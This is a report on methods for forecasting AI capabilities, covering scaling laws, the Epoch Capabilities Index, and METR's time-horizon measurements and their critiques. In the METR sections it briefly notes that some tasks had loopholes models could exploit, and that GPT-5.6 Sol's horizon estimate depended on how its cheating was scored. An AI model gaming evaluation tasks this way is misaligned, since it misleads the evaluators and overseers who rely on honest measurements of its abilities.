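*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related loss to task scores. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as models improved, changed direction or rose suddenly.

Small changes in the experiment also changed the result. Lourie and colleagues found that one training dataset seemed to give better results on a question-answering task when they measured loss on web text, but another seemed better when they measured loss on program code. They also compared ten tasks that two research teams both used. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, showed a clean trend in one team's results and an irregular one in the other's. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have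 no trend in one team's results, but only because that team's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. The team that ran the original experiments claims that averages over dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than single tasks. Still, a forecaster should check that a task has followed a regular curve before extrapolating from it, since most of these tasks did not.

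Researchers have since found ways to reduce the errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) fitted a power law directly from compute to the logarithm of accuracy, without first predicting loss. It used models of up to 17 billion parameters and kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. This predicted larger models better than the two-step method, in which errors accumulate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network trained on the training histories of open models instead of a fixed equation. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a logistic curve.

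Neither method solves the problem of small models that score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with it by giving the models graded amounts of help. Even a model that fails every question on the original benchmark improves smoothly as the hints become stronger, and researchers can use this pattern to forecast how a larger model will do without hints. The median forecast error for the largest models was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. If this works for long agent tasks, developers could estimate progress on problems like the 15 that OpenAI left out, but nobody yet knows what a comparable hint would be for a month-long software task.

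### Prediction from released models

Training a series of models is expensive, and outside forecasters can't copy a developer's methods. They can instead fit a curve to models that many developers have already released. Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 and called it "observational scaling". They inferred a few underlying abilities from the models' scores on many benchmarks. The data are plentiful, but the models differ in much more than compute.

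In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) handled these differences by predicting the score a good model can reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) and tested more than 2,000 of these themselves. Most had gone through post-training, the further training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text.

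Ordinary regression estimates the average score at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression, which here finds a boundary with 98% of the scores below it. They chose 98% because the very highest scores included many outliers. The boundary is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*q*(*z*) = *q*₀ + *m* / (1 + e^(−(*u* + *vz*))),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used before post-training, *q*₀ is the lowest score, *m* is the rise from bottom to top, and *u* and *v* set the position and steepness of the curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundary is 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH.

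In a backtest, the boundary was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next three months. If the boundary held, 98% of the new models would score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

This test barely penalises a boundary that is too high, because the share can't exceed 100% and even an absurdly high boundary would miss the target by only two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used an error measure that does penalise this. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's error on later models was about 21% lower than the error of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helped predict the boundary, though the flat line is a weak baseline.

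Mathematics was the clearest exception, with more of the newer models than expected beating the old boundary. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest releases, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that rise may come from longer training, since developers can use more compute on a model of fixed size by training it on more text. But a forecaster who treated the early boundary as a limit would have greatly underestimated later scores.

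The backtests covered only levels of compute that occurred in both periods. They therefore show how well a boundary holds for later models of similar compute, but not whether it would hold for a model trained with a hundred times more. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4, by contrast, covered a huge increase in compute, but with the same training methods throughout.

### What compute leaves out

The estimate *C* ≈ 6*ND* covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Predictions from compute are therefore likely to be more reliable for tests of knowledge than for mathematics, where post-training raises scores more. Refitting the curve every few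 months helps, but it can correct for a new training method only after that method has changed the scores.

Training compute doesn't include the compute used at inference either. Krajewski and colleagues include the number of attempts in one of their equations, so forecasters can specify both. That equation covers repeated sampling, but an agent can also use more compute to reason for longer, check its work and correct mistakes.

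Outsiders also rarely have both a compute estimate and a time horizon for the same model, as Costa found. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, partly filled this gap with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Both families also came out before the reinforcement-learning gains of 2025, so a forecaster can't assume that the same slope applies to the models most likely to complete a month-long software task.

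## Combining many benchmarks into one scale and extending it

A forecaster can also extrapolate capability directly over time, without using training compute. This requires several years of data, which a single benchmark seldom provides because most saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

If several models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their results show how much harder the newer one is. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on the newer benchmark with one tested only on the old one.

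### Two models and two benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used these overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Their equation is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *α* depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is large and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a small gain in capability. Psychologists use a similar method, item response theory, to analyse people's answers to individual test questions. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score instead because results on individual questions are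 often unavailable.

Suppose that two models take an easy benchmark and a hard one.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

There are six unknowns (two capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes) but only four scores, so the forecaster has to choose values for two of them. Suppose the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A's score of 73% then means a capability of 1, since *σ*(1) is 0.73, and Model B's 88% means a capability of 2. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must equal Model B's capability, 2. Model A's capability is one unit below that difficulty, and its score is 12%, which is *σ*(−2), so the slope must be 2.

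Suppose a third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. Since *σ*(2) is 0.88 and the slope is 2, the model's capability is 3, one unit above the benchmark's difficulty. The equation predicts that the model would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of puzzles modelled on Winograd schemas, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Without these two fixed values, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would give the same scores, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 would also leave the scores unchanged.

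In the example, four scores determine four unknowns exactly, so no scores are left to check the fit. Ho and colleagues had 253 unknowns and 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They chose the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They also added a small penalty for extreme values, which would otherwise be a problem when every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark. Such scores show that the benchmark is difficult but give little information about how difficult, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

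### The trend and the three-year forecast

The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, but when Ho and colleagues plotted capability against release date, the frontier rose in a roughly straight line from 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). They extended the line by three years and forecast a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028, which would be two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

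To give these numbers a meaning, they related them to METR's time horizons:

50% time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models METR had measured and used the rest to check it. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which matches METR's result, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, somewhat more than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. When capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months.

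A horizon of 167 hours, a working month, corresponds to a capability of about 3.74. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the trend reaches that level in August 2027. The confidence interval for the rate gives a range of March 2027 to January 2028, but the true uncertainty is larger because the formula comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most. Ho and colleagues' conversion for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, since their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4. That is nearly a year of full-time work, so assuming 40-hour weeks would greatly underestimate the forecast.

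The same scale can be used to estimate roughly how fast capability would grow if training compute stopped growing. Within three families of Llama models, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.4 units. Allowing for this, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at a fixed level of compute. At 0.3 units a year, the forecast for the month-long task would move from August 2027 to early 2029. This assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods just as quickly without more compute to test them on.

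### Tests on held-out data

Ho and colleagues checked the equation by cross-validation. They split the scores into ten parts, fitted the equation to nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. This shows how well the method fills gaps in existing data, which is easier than predicting future scores because the fit usually includes other models from the same period.

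To test the trend as a forecast, they fitted it only to models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

They also refitted everything 100 times, each time removing a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, so the choice of starting year matters about as much as the choice of benchmarks.

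### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the original fit, so one of the old units equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The index has no maximum. Epoch AI says it covers 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them. Some results come from developers, who may report only their best ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

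The table shows some of the models that held the record, from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
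| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested the model. Anthropic keeps an internal version with its own benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version's scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

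Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Researchers disagree about how much of the acceleration is real.

### A backtest with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150. Adding 15 points a year gives 166 for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167 on its page about the model and at 166 in the comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned earlier.

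The forecast was almost exactly right, but nobody could have made it this way in August 2025, because Epoch AI estimated the 15-point rate later, partly from models newer than GPT-5. A forecaster at the time would have had to choose where to start the trend. Each rate below is the slope of a line between two models, using the scores from September 2026.

| Start of the trend | Points per year up to GPT-5 | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
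|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 9.9 | 160.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 16.9 | 168.1 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.8 | 165.9 |

Astra's score is therefore good evidence that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 continued for another year. It counts against a return to the slower average since GPT-4, and strongly against a halt. It doesn't establish the rate precisely, because if the score is uncertain by about three points either way, as Claude Fable 5's is, any steady rate from 13 to 19 points a year would have passed the test. We also can't tell from a single success how often the method fails, especially when a new way of training arrives, as one did in September 2024.

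The Epoch AI forecast from the 1 September data is a cleaner test, because it was complete before Astra's release. The trend gave 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra fell well inside the interval, though the forecast reached less than three months past the last record in the data. For 12 November, the same trend gives 168.0, with an interval of 164.5 to 174.1. An undated Globaia dashboard based on Epoch AI's data shows the frontier at 174. If that figure is from mid-November, the frontier was about five months ahead of the trend and at the very top of the interval. Some of the gap may come from refitting, since the dashboard lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126.

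A correct forecast of the index also leaves a lot of uncertainty about performance on particular tasks. Astra scored about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, but about eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness.

### Do the units mean anything?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The main objection is that this equality comes from the equation, not from the models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve implies that a rise from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in capability as one from 73% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the same gain would take a model from 73% to 96%. Ho and colleagues found that such a line predicted held-out scores as well as the logistic curve did, so the data can't show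 which spacing is right.

Ho and colleagues' formula equates a steady rise in capability with exponential growth in time horizons, measured in hours. Neither description is more correct, so whether AI seems to be improving "steadily" or "explosively" depends partly on the scale used.

Forecasters can often avoid this problem by converting the index back into a quantity with a natural unit. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each level of the ECI. At the index's launch, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change the conversion too, so the expected scores would stay the same.

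This defence works only where there are data. Beyond the best current model, the forecaster has to assume that the trend stays straight, and a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another. The choice of scale makes little difference to a forecast over a few months but could make a large difference over several years, and no test on past scores can show which scale to extend.

### Benchmarks that follow the models

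Researchers build new benchmarks around what current models can't do yet but might do soon. Developers then train their models to do well on the benchmarks that attract attention. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data date from 2024 or later, and many of them test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which are also the strengths of reasoning models. If the mix of tests shifts towards what new models do best, the index rises faster than it would with the old mix.

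Ho and colleagues looked for one form of this bias. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. They then compared capability estimates from these benchmarks with estimates from other benchmarks of similar age. The estimates from optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

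That partly eases the concern that developers train for particular tests, but not the wider objection. Benchmarks that no developer reports may still favour the same kinds of task, because their designers also need answers that a program can check. Removing benchmarks at random doesn't help either, since the remaining ones share the bias. A forecaster could learn more by fixing a set of varied tasks now and running every new model on it for years, though the easier tasks would saturate.

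The weight each subject gets in the index is also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make the method count it almost twice.

### Uneven abilities and missing tasks

No single number can fully describe a model that is better at some things than others. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability score predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did the opposite. Ho and colleagues mention another analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two numbers explain most of the variation. One measures general capability. The other, which the analyst named "Claudiness", measures strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

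Even so, a single number explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity.

A harder problem is that an index covers only tasks that somebody has turned into a benchmark. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but poorly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a table from a 2016 article by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, on what the AI of the time could do. The table omits question answering, programming, mathematics and image generation, so nobody extrapolating from it would have predicted the systems of 2025.

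For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the resources of the human brain. He assumes that the computation needed to discover learning methods as good as the brain's lies between what researchers have already used, at most about 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit for evolution. If every tenfold step in that range is equally likely, and researchers increase their total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse methods with more compute. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range. Erdil has a strong case that extrapolating trends misses new abilities, but his alternative can't yet be used to predict with any precision when they will appear.

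### Several scales instead of one

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a profile. It introduces 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand a task makes, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above. Some cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, or judging what one does and doesn't know. Others cover fields of knowledge, and a few cover features that make any task harder, such as how long or unusual it is.

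GPT-4o applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeded half the time. A model might reach level 4 in knowledge of natural science, for example, but only level 3 in logical reasoning. Because the levels describe the tasks, they don't depend on which other models or benchmarks are in the data, unlike difficulty in Ho and colleagues' equation.

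The profiles also show what a benchmark really tests. Zhou and colleagues found that civil service exam questions, which were supposed to measure logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge.

To predict results on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each language model, using only the questions' demand levels and the model's record of successes and failures. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. This is less impressive if a model usually succeeds, since always predicting success for a model with an 80% success rate would be right 80% of the time. A comparison with assessors that used the text of the questions is better evidence. The assessors that used demand levels made better predictions, especially when Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from the training data.

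Forecasters no longer need a benchmark history for each new task. They could rate the steps of a month-long software project on the 18 scales and see which demands exceed a current model's abilities. That would be more useful than learning that the model's ECI is 14 points too low. But the study used text questions, most of which take far less than a working day, and errors can build up over weeks and cause a project to fail even if the model can do every step. The profiles also describe existing models and don't include dates. To predict when a future model will succeed, a forecaster would need a trend for each scale, measured on many models over several years, and would still have to decide how far to extend it.

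## Measuring and extending the length of tasks AI can complete

METR states its time horizons in hours of human work, so a forecaster can extrapolate them towards month-long tasks without first converting from an index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since changed the tasks twice, and the first change raised the estimate of recent growth.

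### From timed tasks to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 were new and take people 30 seconds at most. These short tasks made it possible to measure models from before 2023, which could do very little else.

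| Time for a person | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast |

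To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The study used more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no attempts by these professionals.

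Each model then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs). Every run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the suite. A task from a family of four gets half the normal weight, so the whole family counts as two tasks.

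They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

*p* = *σ*(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

This is the logistic curve from the opening section, written with Ho and colleagues' function *σ* and with *β* in place of *k*. As before, *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon. To succeed 80% of the time, a model needs odds of four to one, which gives

80% horizon = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

Both horizons therefore come from the same curve, and the ratio between them depends only on its steepness. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was flatter, the ratio was almost 11.

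A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. According to METR, when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years. The line through all 12 leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. At 80% success, the doubling time was almost the same, 204 days.

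Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times with random selections of task families, tasks and runs. A selection with easier tasks raises every model's horizon, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope much. They are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also compares 31 failed runs by GPT-4 with 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that hadn't worked in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, since the tasks it failed were harder. Even so, recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer, so repeating failed actions less often helps explain why time horizons grew.

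### New tasks and a steeper line

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. This left 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved the tests to different software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

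| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

All five new estimates are within the old intervals. But GPT-4's horizon fell by a third while GPT-5's rose by more than half, so the trend line through the estimates became steeper. The change of software mattered less. On the old tasks, it lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, each of the three models that METR ran on both the old and new software had nearly the same horizon on both.

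The doubling time depends on both the suite and the year in which the trend starts.

| Start of the trend | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 agree partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends use the same early results. For the later periods, METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It has no strict rule for choosing tasks, and another reasonable selection could give a different rate.

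On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the values in a fit from becoming extreme. Such a penalty most affects the estimates for the strongest models, because they fail too few tasks for the data alone to determine the curve. In METR's *Notes* for that month, Alexander Barry studies how other modelling choices affect the estimates.

Kinniment and colleagues published a larger revision in November. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

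### The choice of starting year

Time Horizon 1.1 estimates that horizons double every 197 days if the trend starts in 2019, or every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, that is 3.6-fold growth at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one.

From the beginning, there was some evidence of a faster trend. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

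The same analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its compute to 50%. That is a 50-fold increase without a larger budget, but shifting the remaining compute could then at most double it. This limit is a good reason to doubt that the fastest rate will last for years, but it doesn't establish when growth will slow. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that a sharp slowdown had not begun by September 2026.

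Starting in 2024 also leaves only about two years of data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the slope is then the largest source of expected error in any forecast more than two years ahead. Starting in 2019 gives a longer record, but the early data come from models with horizons of a few seconds or minutes, built before developers had trained models to reason at length. Forecasters have no statistical test to determine which period the next two years will resemble, so they should calculate dates with both a fast rate and a slow one.

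Anyone extending the trend also has to choose its shape. METR compared an exponential curve with a linear one and with a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better, although the comparison ended with models from March 2025. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

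### The human times behind the curve

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of them have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. In the original suite, 6 of 14 such tasks had measured times. The figures are therefore least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for forecasting month-long work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the estimates of how long tasks take humans as uncertain. The confidence intervals for models' time horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is expected if the errors in the estimates are similar at all task lengths. For example, if every task took humans twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

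The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human completion times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR used only successful attempts to time tasks, which probably makes the tasks look too short, since people who would have needed longer are more likely to give up. In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

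Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human sample is so small and biased that the results are almost meaningless. He is right that a different group of people could have produced very different times. But if the group was too fast or too slow by the same factor on every task, a forecast of growth would change little. An error that varies with task length would distort the forecast much more. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, so that a task recorded as eight hours would take a typical professional 16. Recent models would then have horizons twice as long as reported, while early models' horizons stayed the same, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

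Kwa and colleagues may have encountered this type of error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's times are estimates of how long engineers who know the code well would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate how long an outsider would need, especially on the easier tasks. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and growth look too fast.

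BRIDGE, a method published in February 2026, reverses the procedure and uses model results to infer how long tasks take people. This works because human time and difficulty for AI are closely related. In the 2025 study, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' success rates. If models do about as well on a task that no one has timed as on tasks that take people four hours, that task probably takes people about four hours too.

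This method could put many benchmarks on METR's scale without paying anyone to do the tasks. But Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so an inferred time in that range could be wrong by a factor of ten. The method would also overestimate the time for a task that is easy for people but unusually hard for AI. And if every model fails a task, as is likely with many month-long projects, the results show only that the task is hard.

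### The ceiling of the suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, as Lee explains. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth even at the fast rate. METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The jump to 12 hours, twice the horizon of a model released two months earlier, may have been a real acceleration or largely measurement noise.

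When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The fitted curve can still give a longer horizon, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how its cheating was scored.

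More long tasks would raise the ceiling. The 17 that METR added in January lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on month-long tasks would be very expensive. If three people each did 20 tasks of 167 hours, they would work 10,020 hours, four times the total in the 2025 study. That figure excludes the hours of people who fail or give up. METR will therefore probably have to estimate how long such tasks take people.

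### Reliability above 50%

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the worry that Mythos had "broken" the chart a red herring. He argues that the suite is too easy only at 50% success and would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about the 80% threshold, since Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a length at which mistakes in the longest tasks matter less. If METR can measure 80% horizons reliably up to 16 hours, the series has room for two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the fast rate and 14 at the original one.

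Marcus also objects that nobody has data at success rates of 95% or 99%, so the trend there could differ. METR expects it to be similar because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable guess, but both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and very rare failures may have causes that the curve doesn't capture.

Measuring 99% reliability directly would take very many tasks. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect result on 300 tasks would barely establish 99%. The tasks would need to be of similar length but otherwise varied, or they might miss the situations in which the model fails. They would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99%. The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath found faults in far more than 2% of tasks.

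Calculating the 99% horizon from the existing curve doesn't avoid the problem. The formula is *h* × 99^(−1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5's original result, it gives about 7 seconds. If the model's 80% horizon had been a fifth of its 50% horizon, as was typical in the 2025 study, it would give about 80 seconds. The two estimates also fall on either side of one minute, where Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates.

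### Extending the trend to 167 hours

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From a newer starting point, the estimated wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(167/*h*), the number of doublings still needed, where *h* is the current horizon in hours.

For the 50% version of the question, one starting point below the 16-hour ceiling is Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

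Naam reports a higher estimate from Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours in November 2026, apparently at 50% success. Todd converted this figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it is not a METR measurement. For 80% success, the table starts from Mythos Preview's four hours.

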